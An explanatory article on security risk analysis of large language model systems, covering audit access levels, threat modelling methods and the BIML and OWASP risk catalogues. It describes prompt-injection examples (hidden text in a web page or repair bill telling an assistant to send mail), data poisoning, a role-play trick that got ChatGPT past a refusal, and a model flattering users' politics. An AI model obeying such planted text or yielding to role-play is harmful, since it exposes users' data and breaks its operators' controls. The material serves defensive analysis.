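# Security Risk Analysis of Large Language Model Architectures and the Outside Verification of Closed Models

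## Language model systems, closed models and what can be checked

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and office software on such models, and attackers look for ways to abuse them. Security analysts try to find the weak points first. One of their methods is architectural risk analysis, in which they examine a system's design part by part for weaknesses that can't be seen in any single line of code. They publish the results as risk catalogues, which are lists sorted by component, attack or severity. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) published such an analysis in January 2024, listing 81 risks. Gary McGraw of the institute places 23 of them inside the "black box" of the model itself.

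Risks of that kind are hard to check because the companies that sell the most capable models train them in private and run them on their own servers. A reader usually cannot inspect a particular model to see whether it has a listed weakness. Outside verification means checking a claim about a model without relying on the vendor's word. Experts dispute how far this is possible for a private model. It depends largely on what the claim is about and what the checker can access.

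### From web pages to a working application

Several parties contribute to a language model system before anyone uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release, and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages.

Developers begin by collecting text and other material from across the internet, deleting duplicates and filtering out harmful content. Anyone who publishes a web page may be writing training data, so an attacker could plant material there to change how the trained model behaves. This is called data poisoning.

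Pre-training comes next. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of the network's connections. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer controls this stage almost alone, though some developers rent the chips from a computing company.

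Fine-tuning then makes the model useful to customers. The developer trains it further on smaller, chosen datasets and rewards answers that human raters prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. Much of what a user notices, including which requests the model refuses, comes from this stage. The developer sets the targets here too, but hired labellers and, increasingly, software that generates synthetic examples supply part of the training material. The result is a foundation model, a large trained model on which developers can build many applications.

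Most customers reach the foundation model only through a hosted service. The vendor runs the model on its own machines, puts a system prompt (standing instructions that users normally do not see) before each conversation, filters inputs and outputs, and offers public access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, content processing and web access.

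A second company may build an LLM application on top of the service, such as a customer-service assistant for an airline. That company writes its own prompts and decides what the model can access. Often it adds retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. It may also connect tools, so that the model's output can trigger a database query, an email or a payment. An agent is a system that works towards a goal through many such steps. The application's developer controls the permissions and the document store, but not the weights or what strangers write in the emails and web pages that the software fetches. The vendor continues to update the model and its filters after release, so the application's behaviour can change even when its developer has changed nothing.

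A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides the path data takes into eight stages, treats them as security boundaries, and lists who might tamper with what. The author of a web page can reach the system through retrieval, a contributor to a dataset through training, a supplier through a doctored plug-in or model file, and an employee through logs and deployment settings.

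Their survey also gives a good reason to analyse the application separately from the model. Text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. The remedy also depends on where the problem lies. An airline can delete a poisoned document from its own store, but if the training data was poisoned, only the model's vendor can address the cause.

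### Flaws and bugs

Software security specialists have long distinguished bugs from design flaws. In *Avoiding the Top 10 Software Security Design Flaws*, Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014) define a bug as an implementation problem, such as a count that is off by one. A design flaw is a mistake in the design itself, and it can exist even if the programmers implemented the design correctly. Suppose the airline's assistant shows one passenger another passenger's booking. If the design called for a permission check and a programmer left it out, that is a bug. If nobody planned a check, it is a design flaw, and a reviewer won't find it by comparing the code with the design.

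Years before anyone sold a chatbot built on a large language model, Arce and colleagues drew up ten rules, including one to keep data strictly separate from control instructions and never act on instructions from untrusted sources. Language model applications have great trouble following this rule because the model receives the operator's prompt, the user's request and the retrieved web page as one run of text, and nothing in that format forces it to treat the web page only as data. This makes prompt injection possible, where a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for any assistant that summarises it to forward the user's mail.

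The defect in that case has two parts, neither of which is a faulty line of code. The model does not reliably separate instructions from data, and only those who train it can improve that. The application also lets the model send mail without asking the user, which the application's developer can change quickly. An outsider with an account can test the model and application together, but it is harder to find out how much each contributes because the vendor's filters and hidden prompts come between the tester and the model.

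### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model is one whose weights the vendor keeps private and which others can use only through a service. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that anyone studying such a model can see the text that goes in and the text that comes out, but not the procedure in between. That procedure may involve one or more models, along with prompts, filters and web searches, so an observer cannot safely attribute the product's behaviour to the language model inside it.

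Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them. The downloaded weights don't change, so other people can repeat a test on them, even a year later. The vendor of a closed model can repair it for all customers at once, whereas nobody can recall weights after release.

Models with open weights often lack open training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) distinguishes models such as OLMo, whose makers publish the training data and code along with the weights, from models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose makers withhold the data. Most prominent releases resemble DeepSeek-R1. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which asks for detailed information about the training data, and found that none of them met that requirement. Anyone can inspect every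 weight in DeepSeek-R1 and still not know which documents it was trained on. Outsiders investigating whether training data was poisoned can therefore learn little more from such models than from closed ones.

Researchers use open-weight models as surrogates for closed models they cannot inspect. The leading open-weight models are now close to closed ones in ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the scores that the leading open-weight models held on 3 December 2026. The gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. Laboratories may have reached those scores sooner with models they did not release. Similar scores are also weak evidence that two models are built alike, since models can do equally well on a set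 of tests and still differ in their data, training and weaknesses.

### Levels of access

There are many levels of access between a customer's account and a vendor's complete files. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sorted them into categories in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and most later writers have kept those categories with minor changes.

| Level | What the outsider has | A question it can answer |
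|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Does any prompt in this set make the assistant reveal its hidden instructions? |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities of possible next words | How much probability did the model give to the second most likely diagnosis? |
| White-box | The ability to inspect the weights and internal activity and to run computations on them, including further training | Does the model's internal activity differ according to the user's politics? |
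| Outside-the-box | Information about how the vendor built and deployed the model: data, code, documents, internal test results | Did the training data contain planted documents? |

The diagnosis question shows why even a little internal information helps. A tester with black-box access can ask the model how confident it is, but Michaelov and colleagues point out that the number it gives is not guaranteed to reflect the probabilities it computed. A tester with grey-box access can read those probabilities directly.

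Casper and colleagues explain white-box access with the example of a reviewer who worries that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their political views. With black-box access, the reviewer can collect conversations and look for flattery, but finding none doesn't rule it out in the next conversation. With white-box access, the reviewer can train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and test whether it can distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If it can't, the model probably has no internal signal of users' politics to adapt its answers to. This is stronger evidence than any number of transcripts, though a poor classifier could miss the signal.

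White-box access includes grey-box access, which in turn includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. Someone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 has white-box access but hardly any information from outside the box. A regulator could have many of a vendor's documents but no way to run a computation on the weights.

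Writers use "grey-box" in more than one sense. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical holder of grey-box access is a business that deploys another company's model and has the logs, prompts, document stores and records of tool use. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, which the discussion below follows, that business sees everything about its own application but has only black-box access to the foundation model. Writers disagree about how much access a proper review requires. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) have since proposed separate grades for access to the model, information about it and time to examine it.

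### Four kinds of claim

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The claim has to be specific because one like "our model is secure" is too vague to check. Outsiders might usefully check four kinds of claims.

Some claims concern how the vendor built the model: which data it used, what it filtered out and how much computing power the training took. The direct evidence for these claims is the data, the code and the records made at the time, all of which the vendor holds. The finished model contains only indirect traces of its training, and questioning it is a poor way to learn how it was trained.

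Claims about a model's behaviour are the easiest for outsiders to test. A vendor may state that its model refuses to write malware or resists prompt injection. Anyone with an account can try to make the model fail, and one failure refutes a claim that it never does. Testers cannot confirm such a claim, because they cannot try every input. Michaelov and colleagues find closed models good enough for showing that a behaviour can occur, but good enough "only in principle" for measuring a model's general performance, because the vendor may change the model between tests.

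Customers may also want to know whether the model that answers them is the one named on the bill. A single name can cover several snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of a model. Michaelov and colleagues count three for GPT-4o, with a default that may change from one to another. Brundage and colleagues report that providers under heavy load have swapped in weaker models, or versions compressed to reduce running costs, without telling evaluators. Even an honest, detailed document about a model cannot show whether that model handled a given request. The evidence has to come from the service itself, through either statistical comparison of its outputs or attestation, which is a signed statement from secure hardware about which program it is running.

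Finally, vendors make claims about how they manage risk: that they test each model before release, that somebody has the authority to stop a launch, and that staff report incidents and managers act on them. Prompting the model or inspecting its weights won't show whether these claims are true. Brundage and colleagues list material that could, including board minutes, approval emails, incident reports and interviews with staff. They add that companies' claims in this area have often been too vague to verify.

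Vendors rarely separate these claims. A vendor that calls its model safe from data poisoning is claiming that nobody planted documents in the training data, that no trigger phrase sets off hidden behaviour, and that customers receive the same model the company tested. Evidence on the first claim comes from the training data, on the second from tests and inspection of the weights, and on the third from measurements of the live service. No single method covers all three, so the sections below are organised by type of evidence. They start with expert study of a model's design, the method that produced the risk catalogues.

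## How analysts find risks in a system's design

Architectural risk analysis starts with a drawing of the system. For example, an insurer might plan an assistant for motor claims that runs on a closed model rented from a vendor. Policyholders upload claim forms, repair bills and medical reports through a web page, and software converts these files to text. The insurer's application combines that text with its own instructions and the customer's policy record, then sends the prompt to the vendor's API. The reply may contain a summary for a claims handler or a command to send an email. An analyst can find serious weaknesses in this design before anyone writes the code.

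### From a drawing to a set of remedies

The analyst draws a box for each component and data store, and an arrow for each flow of data. Anything missing from the drawing will probably be missing from the analysis. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) therefore advises developers to draw the data collection behind a model even when a provider did it for them. The insurer's drawing should likewise have a box for the vendor's training data, although the insurer can write almost nothing in it.

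Next the analyst marks the trust boundaries. An uploaded bill crosses one when its text enters the prompt, because anyone who files a claim can write the bill themselves. The model's reply crosses another when it reaches the mail software. Designers easily overlook this second boundary. The reply arrives over a connection the insurer set up and trusts, but a stranger's document may have shaped its contents.

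The analyst then considers whether each attack that others have recorded could succeed at each boundary. For example, a claimant could use white text on a white repair bill to tell the assistant to email out another customer's file. Von der Assen and colleagues built ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates part of this search. Users draw the system with 72 labelled symbols, and the software looks up matching attacks in three public collections. People still have to review the suggestions because many won't apply.

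Old attacks are a poor guide to weaknesses unique to a new design, so analysts also look for ambiguities. They often study the design separately and then compare their interpretations. One may have assumed that a claims handler approves every email, while another noticed that the assistant sends "routine" messages by itself. If nobody has defined "routine", the analysts have found a design flaw. They also check what the system depends on, such as the software that reads uploaded files, the mail service and the model. The model is a weak dependency because the vendor can change it without telling the insurer.

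The analyst ranks the resulting risks by likelihood and impact. Some organisations calculate both, while others use labels such as "high" and "low". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a middle course used in the British government's National Risk Register, where officials score threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks and plot them on one grid.

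The last step is to choose remedies. The insurer could restrict the mail software to the address on the customer's policy, put only one customer's records in a prompt, and have a handler approve anything unusual. None of these requires a better model, but each changes the design, so the analyst updates the drawing and checks the new parts.

### From software security to machine learning

In the 1990s, security work mostly meant finding and fixing individual bugs in finished products, an approach specialists called "penetrate and patch". McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) recall in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* that the large number of bugs made this look like progress, while hardly anyone dealt with the engineering that produced them.

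Gary McGraw was among those who argued for working on the design instead. According to his own career history (McGraw, 2026), he worked at the software security company Cigital from 1995 until 2016. In a 2024 interview with Rik Farrow for the computing association USENIX, he said that he had written two books on the security of the Java programming language and had wondered why such good engineers made so many security mistakes. He decided that they had nowhere to learn how to avoid them, and in 2001 he and John Viega published *Building Secure Software*.

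McGraw's approach to software security includes "touchpoints", practices that developers add to their normal work. Code review comes first and architectural risk analysis second. For machine learning, a BIML researcher recommends starting with the architecture instead. In Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, the researcher attributes 60% or more of the security risk to the datasets used to train, test and operate a system, and the rest to the algorithms, source code and other technical parts. This is a personal estimate, but if it is roughly right, someone who reviews only the code will miss most of the risk.

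McGraw trained in artificial intelligence before he worked in security, and published his first paper on neural networks in 1989. He returned to the subject after retiring from industry and has worked at BIML since 2019. He told Farrow that the people building deep neural networks knew nothing about security. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when specialists concentrated on penetration testing and buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

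Many specialists would call BIML's method threat modelling, and BIML accepts the term. Adam Shostack, who reviews published threat models on the Shostack + Friends Blog, sees little value in arguing over the name. Touzet and colleagues, however, use "threat modelling" for risks that usually involve an adversary who intends harm, while BIML's analyses also include unintended failures.

### The nine-part model and the black box

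BIML's 2020 analysis covers machine learning in general. McGraw and colleagues divided a typical system into nine parts: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm (which runs the trained model on a new input) and outputs. They drew processes as ovals and things as rectangles, joined by arrows showing the flow of information. They then looked for risks in each part, followed by risks in the system as a whole.

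McGraw and colleagues illustrated the scheme with Google's translation system. The raw data included text from Wikipedia and news sites. Google assembled this text into pairs of sentences in two languages, split the pairs into training and test sets, trained the networks, and evaluated them with a standard score for machine translation. The system's inputs were sentences in one language, and its outputs were sentences in another. Google had published enough for McGraw and colleagues to write something in every box, though it had been vague about the sources of the data.

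One of the risks they listed under raw data is "looping", in which a system's output ends up in its own training data. They mention a rumour that this happened to Google Translate in its early days, when it learned from web pages it had translated. Looping can happen without an attack, and a reviewer who read only the code would have no reason to suspect it. The problem becomes visible when someone draws a diagram of the system and includes an arrow from the outputs back to the raw data.

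In 2024 BIML adapted the model to large language models. McGraw told Decipher's *Q&A* that "four of the components just got put in a black box". He described the decisions a vendor makes for its customers: which training set to use, how to divide it, and how to judge when training is finished. Those decisions belong to dataset assembly, datasets and evaluation. The fourth component is probably the learning algorithm. McGraw did not name it in that conversation, but he told Farrow that fine-tuning, a further stage of learning, takes place inside the black box.

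A customer of a closed model has more than four boxes to worry about. The table applies the nine parts to the insurer's assistant.

| Part | What the insurer can write in the box |
|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | Its own claims documents; for the vendor's sources, only what the vendor chooses to publish |
| Dataset assembly | Nothing about how the vendor selected or cleaned the text |
| Datasets | Nothing about their actual contents |
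| Learning algorithm | A general outline at best |
| Evaluation | The vendor's published scores and the insurer's own tests of the assistant |
| Inputs | Its instructions, policy records and uploads, but not any text the vendor adds |
| Model | A name and perhaps a version date |
| Inference algorithm | The settings the API offers, but not the vendor's filters or any switching between models |
| Outputs | Every reply, after the vendor has filtered it |

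If the insurer downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own computers, it could fill in the model and inference boxes. The boxes for the vendor's data and training would usually stay empty. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'*, McGraw complains that when vendors make decisions about risk, "they don't tell you how they did that."

An empty box is still useful in an analysis. The insurer can write down its assumptions, for example that nobody planted documents in the training data, and ask the vendor for evidence. It can also design the rest of the system so that a wrong assumption does limited damage.

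### STRIDE and STPA

Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in the late 1990s to examine system diagrams systematically. The name is an acronym for six classes of threat. In the common "per element" version, the analyst considers which of the six could affect each box and arrow.

| Class | Meaning | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another person or component | Someone logs in as a policyholder and asks about that person's claim |
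| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An intruder edits the instructions that the application adds to every prompt |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A handler denies approving an email, and the insurer kept no log |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to someone who should not see it | The assistant quotes one customer's medical report to another |
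| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Thousands of huge uploads use up the insurer's allowance with the vendor |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that nobody granted | A claimant's document makes the assistant send mail from the insurer's account |

STRIDE helps an analyst decide which threats to ask the vendor about, even for a box in the diagram that the insurer cannot fill in. For example, the analyst can ask whether someone could tamper with the training data. The method is less useful for harm without an attacker. If the model invents a policy exclusion and a handler rejects a valid claim because of it, the customer loses money, but none of STRIDE's six threat classes describes the event well.

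Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) handles such cases better. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for safety engineering, and Touzet and colleagues propose adapting it, along with other established techniques, to advanced AI. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as a privacy breach or a wrongly rejected claim, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. For every control action, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe: the controller fails to act when it should, acts when it shouldn't, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or continues too long.

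Sending email is a control action in the insurer's system. The assistant might fail to warn a customer about a deadline. It might send a medical report to the wrong address, send a rejection before the handler has decided, or keep demanding documents after the insurer has settled the claim. For each failure, the analyst looks for possible causes and writes a constraint to prevent it, such as "the assistant must not send a rejection before the handler has decided".

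The insurer can enforce that constraint in its own software without knowing anything about the model's weights, so STPA is well suited to applications built on closed models. It is much less helpful for explaining why the model would issue a premature rejection. The analyst can list misleading documents, poor training and planted triggers as possible causes, but only the vendor has the records and internal access to investigate most of them.

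### Attack trees and their arithmetic

Attackers often need several steps to reach their goal. An attack tree puts the goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. The attacker must complete every step below an AND node, but needs only one of the steps below an OR node. An attack-defence tree adds the controls that make particular steps harder.

If the steps are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND node: *P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B). At an OR node the attacker fails only if every route fails, so *P*(A or B) = 1 − (1 − *P*(A)) × (1 − *P*(B)).

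Suppose an attacker wants to get a customer's file out of the insurer and tries each of two routes once. The probabilities here are invented. In the injection route, hidden text survives conversion with probability 0.5, the model follows it with probability 0.2, and the mail software accepts the attacker's address with probability 0.9, so the route succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. In the password route, the attacker steals an employee's login with probability 0.05 and downloads the file unnoticed with probability 0.6, so the route succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.91 × 0.97, or about 11.7%.

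The insurer can measure or control most of these figures, but the 0.2 depends on the closed model. If the true value could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.8, the total ranges from 3.9% to 38%. If the insurer restricts outgoing mail to customers' registered addresses, and this lowers the chance of getting past the mail software from 0.9 to 0.05, the total ranges only from 3.0% to 4.9%. The insurer still knows no more about the model, but that uncertainty now has much less effect on the total.

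The calculation assumes independence. An attacker can reuse wording that has worked once, so a hundred uploads to the same model are not independent trials. Someone who steals an employee's login may also be able to change the mail settings, which would make the two routes dependent.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies attack-defence trees to a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians, retrieves medical records and calls outside tools. It builds one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and blocking access to them. Each path has preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, followed by an execution step.

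They scored the steps for ease of attack instead of estimating probabilities. For each step, they found a similar vulnerability in a public register of software flaws and took its ratings under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used standard. The score is *E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*. The factors represent how close the attacker must get, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a legitimate user has to do something. A higher score means an easier attack. An OR node takes the highest score below it because the attacker can choose the easiest option. An AND node takes the lowest because the hardest step limits the attack.

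In the prompt-injection branch, Nagaraja and Bahsi listed five ways to control what reaches the model. Compromising a user's computer scored 3.89, stealing a user's login and being a malicious user each scored 2.84, intercepting web traffic scored 2.22, and stealing a session's API key scored 2.07. The OR rule takes the highest score, 3.89. The injection itself had the same score, so the whole path scored 3.89. Adding 3.60 for the damage that manipulated medical advice could do, and rounding up, gave 7.5 out of 10, which is high on the CVSS scale.

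The tree also helps with choosing defences. Nagaraja and Bahsi calculate that better protection of users' computers would reduce the score for that step from 3.89 to 2.22. Under their rules, the score for the whole path would only fall to 2.84, because an attacker could still steal a login. Adding strong multi-factor authentication would not reduce it further, since a malicious user can log in legitimately. The hospital would also have to limit what ordinary accounts can do. Nagaraja and Bahsi conclude that many attacks pass through a few shared choke points, where one control can block several paths.

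Their scores are less useful as measures of risk. Five equally easy ways in receive the same score as one, and a chain of five hard steps receives the same score as a single hard step. Adding a weakness can even make a system look safer, because they set the complexity of the execution step by a majority vote among the preconditions, with ties counting as "high". For example, a path with one easy precondition has a score of 3.89. Adding a second, more complex way in ties the vote, so the execution step counts as complex and the path's score falls to 2.22, although the attacker can still use the easy way.

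The scoring also leaves out how often the particular model in the hospital's system would follow a hidden instruction, which made the most difference to the insurer. Nagaraja and Bahsi took the scores for prompt injection from recorded flaws in other products. Those scores may be reasonable starting points for an early design review, but they don't measure how the hospital's model behaves.

### How far to trust the results

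To test how well people find threats, researchers need a correct list for comparison, and experts have to write it. Von der Assen and colleagues asked participants to recreate experts' threat model of a healthcare platform, but acknowledged that they could not prove the experts' version complete or correct. A "missed" threat in such a study is one that the experts thought of and the participants didn't. Nobody can count the threats that both groups overlooked, so a short list of threats is poor evidence of a safe design.

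Two competent analysts can produce different lists of risks for the same system. One may draw the vendor's service as a single box, while the other splits it into a filter, a model and a log, and so finds more places where something could go wrong. They may have different attackers in mind, or know about different attacks. They may also classify the same event differently. One might treat white text on a repair bill as tampering with the prompt, and the other as elevation of privilege. If they disagree about the insurer's own software, they can look at the code or talk to its developers, but they may have no evidence to settle whether the vendor screened its training data carefully.

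Ranking the risks requires further judgement. Touzet and colleagues distinguish scenario building, which traces how a hazard could lead to harm, from risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to that path, and they consider both necessary. Architectural risk analysis mainly builds scenarios, and its "high" and "low" labels are often based on little more than experience. ThreatFinderAI can run 100,000 simulations to turn experts' best-case and worst-case estimates into a curve of probable losses, but more simulations cannot improve the estimates. An expert at the insurer would have very little basis for estimating how often a vendor's training data contains a planted trigger.

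McGraw and colleagues expect the risks of their generic system to apply "almost certainly" to any specific one. That is reasonable if it means that every designer should consider them, but it does not show whether a particular vendor has left a weakness open or how likely anyone is to exploit it. The number of risks listed does not measure how dangerous a system is either, since an analyst can split one risk into three or merge three into one. BIML listed 78 risks for machine learning in general and 81 for large language models, but this difference does not show that language models are more dangerous.

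## The published lists of risks and what they rest on

After finishing its own analysis, an insurer can check published risk catalogues for anything it missed. Four are particularly useful for language models, and each was compiled differently. A few experts produced BIML's by studying a design. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community, ranks risks mainly by a vote of practitioners. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks from the research literature. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues attackers' methods from documented cases. A risk may therefore appear on a list because it has harmed someone, or only because experts find it plausible.

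### The Berryville lists

BIML published its list of 78 machine learning risks in January 2020. Each risk has a label giving its component, number and name, such as "raw:8:looping", and suggested controls follow the risks for each component. McGraw and colleagues said they did the work mostly to organise their own thinking, though they expected engineers and security specialists to find it useful too.

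McGraw and colleagues also picked the ten risks they considered most important. Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them, came first, although they suspected that this attack already received more attention than it deserved. Some of the other nine risks need no attacker. An overfitted model, for example, has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. They included such engineering failures because they believe an unreliable system cannot be secure.

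In January 2024 McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett adapted the list to language models in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*. Its summary, quoted on a 2024 jmason.ie page of the same title, describes 81 risks sorted by component, with further groups for the black box and for the system as a whole.

Recursive pollution, the first risk in the new top ten, occurs when errors in published output enter the training data of later models and grow. It appeared in 2020 as "looping" but was not in the top ten then. McGraw used a bell curve to explain to Decipher that training strengthens the common cases in the middle and cuts off the rare ones in the tails, such as the fine points that medical experts argue about. Each further round of training on machine output removes more of the rare cases. Experiments have since produced the effect, though researchers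 disagree about how badly it would damage future models.

Data debt is the other risk that BIML considers most serious. *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as the debt a developer takes on by training a model on enormous datasets that contain a lot of "poison, garbage, nonsense, and noise". Cleaning out this material is often very hard, and some of it can't be removed at all. A developer that doesn't clean the data saves money at first, but everyone who later builds on the model inherits the problem.

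McGraw and Farrow discussed several other top-ten risks in their interview. Improper use means applying a word predictor to a job other than word prediction; their example was medicine. Prompt manipulation means wording a request so that the model behaves in ways its developer tried to prevent. McGraw described getting ChatGPT to do something it had just refused by asking it to pretend to be Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Poison in the data means harmful training material, and McGraw's example was an entire source, the internet forum 4chan.

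Data ownership concerns books, articles and pictures that developers used without permission and that attackers may be able to recover from the finished model. Farrow had watched the security researcher Nicholas Carlini show how to extract almost exact copies of paintings from image models. Encoding integrity concerns the conversion of raw data into a form that a model can learn from. McGraw and colleagues illustrated this risk in 2020 with an image classifier trained on high-resolution stock photographs of dogs and Facebook pictures of cats. Such a classifier may learn to recognise the type of file instead of the animal. Language models are harder to check for such mistakes because they build their own internal representation of the text that people cannot easily read.

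The 23 black-box risks make up 28% of the list. McGraw put the main ones to Farrow as questions about where the data came from, what the vendor did to clean it and what it contains. The 2020 list gives a more concrete idea of what can go wrong in the components that the vendor now controls:

- An attacker may have poisoned the dataset.
- A model built on an earlier one may have inherited that model's hidden flaws.
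- Errors may have entered when the vendor assembled and encoded the data.
- Nobody else may be able to reproduce the training.
- The vendor may have overlooked overfitting when it evaluated the model.

An insurer can't choose between vendors by comparing them on these points, because BIML found no useful metrics for doing so. Almost no one can afford to repeat the training to see what happens, either. McGraw told Farrow that comparing two datasets would require building two models, at a cost of over a hundred million dollars. BIML therefore addressed the list to regulators as well as engineers, and attached a suggestion for regulators to each of the 23 risks.

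BIML's evidence is mostly published research. Its members meet to discuss papers and keep an annotated bibliography of several hundred. They ranked the risks by their own judgement and had no special access to the inside of closed models. When Farrow asked how they knew the size and cost of GPT-4, McGraw answered "Fishing around a lot" and explained that OpenAI had stopped publishing such figures, so they had asked people in the field. The 23 risks, like the 2020 list, therefore don't show that any particular vendor has a problem.

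One advantage of expert analysis is that it can identify a risk early. McGraw and colleagues listed looping when their only example was a rumour, so a catalogue restricted to confirmed incidents would have left it out.

### OWASP's top ten

In 2023 OWASP, best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, published a similar list for applications built on language models. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time. Prompt injection then seemed comparable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Careful programmers can largely prevent SQL injection, but Wilson now considers the comparison mistaken and prompt injection unavoidable.

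According to SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions [2026]*, sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth place to second in the 2025 edition, supply chain rose from fifth to third, and output handling fell from second to fifth. OWASP folded insecure plug-in design, overreliance, model theft and denial of service into other entries. It also broadened training data poisoning to include tampering with the model itself. The 2025 edition added system prompt leakage and weaknesses in the databases that applications use for retrieval, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

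OWASP released the current edition in early August 2026. It kept all ten categories, renamed one and changed the order of eight.

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential or personal data reaching someone who should not have it |
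| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Harmful actions by a model with too many functions, permissions or too much autonomy |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised data, models or software from suppliers |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Manipulated data that introduces weaknesses, hidden triggers or biases |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that disrupts a service, runs up its costs or lets someone copy the model |
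| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong but credible output that influences a decision or an action |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of hidden instructions, tool descriptions and similar material |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Weaknesses in the numerical indexes that retrieval software searches |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software acting on model output without checking it |

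Most of these entries concern the application, so the insurer can act on them, for example by setting a spending limit. For the renamed eighth entry, OWASP advises developers to keep secrets out of the model's hidden context and to assume that users can discover anything in it.

The 2026 edition was the first to use incident data. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Its classification software found enough detail in 6,639 of them to assign a category. OWASP then gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. With both on a common scale, an entry's score is

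*S* = 0.75 × *V* + 0.25 × *D*,

where *V* represents the vote and *D* the incident data. An entry that trails another in the vote can only overtake it if its lead in the incident data is more than three times as large. Take two entries with invented scores out of 100. One has 95 in the vote and 5 in the data, for a total of 72.5. The other has 30 in the vote and 95 in the data, and its total is only 46.25.

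Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident count alone. OWASP argues that few successful attacks reach a public database because teams work hard to stop them. This may well be true, but the count does not support it. A high count would have confirmed first place, and OWASP attributes the low one to good defences. The count could also be low because practitioners overestimate the danger or because companies do not report attacks on their private applications. To choose between these explanations, OWASP would need to know how many attacks companies faced and how many they stopped.

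Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which ranked near the top in the incident record. This was the widest gap on the list, and misinformation finished seventh. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) separately found a similar gap, with academic research concentrating on novel attacks while misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice. The vote and the incident record agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, so their high ranks are better supported than prompt injection's.

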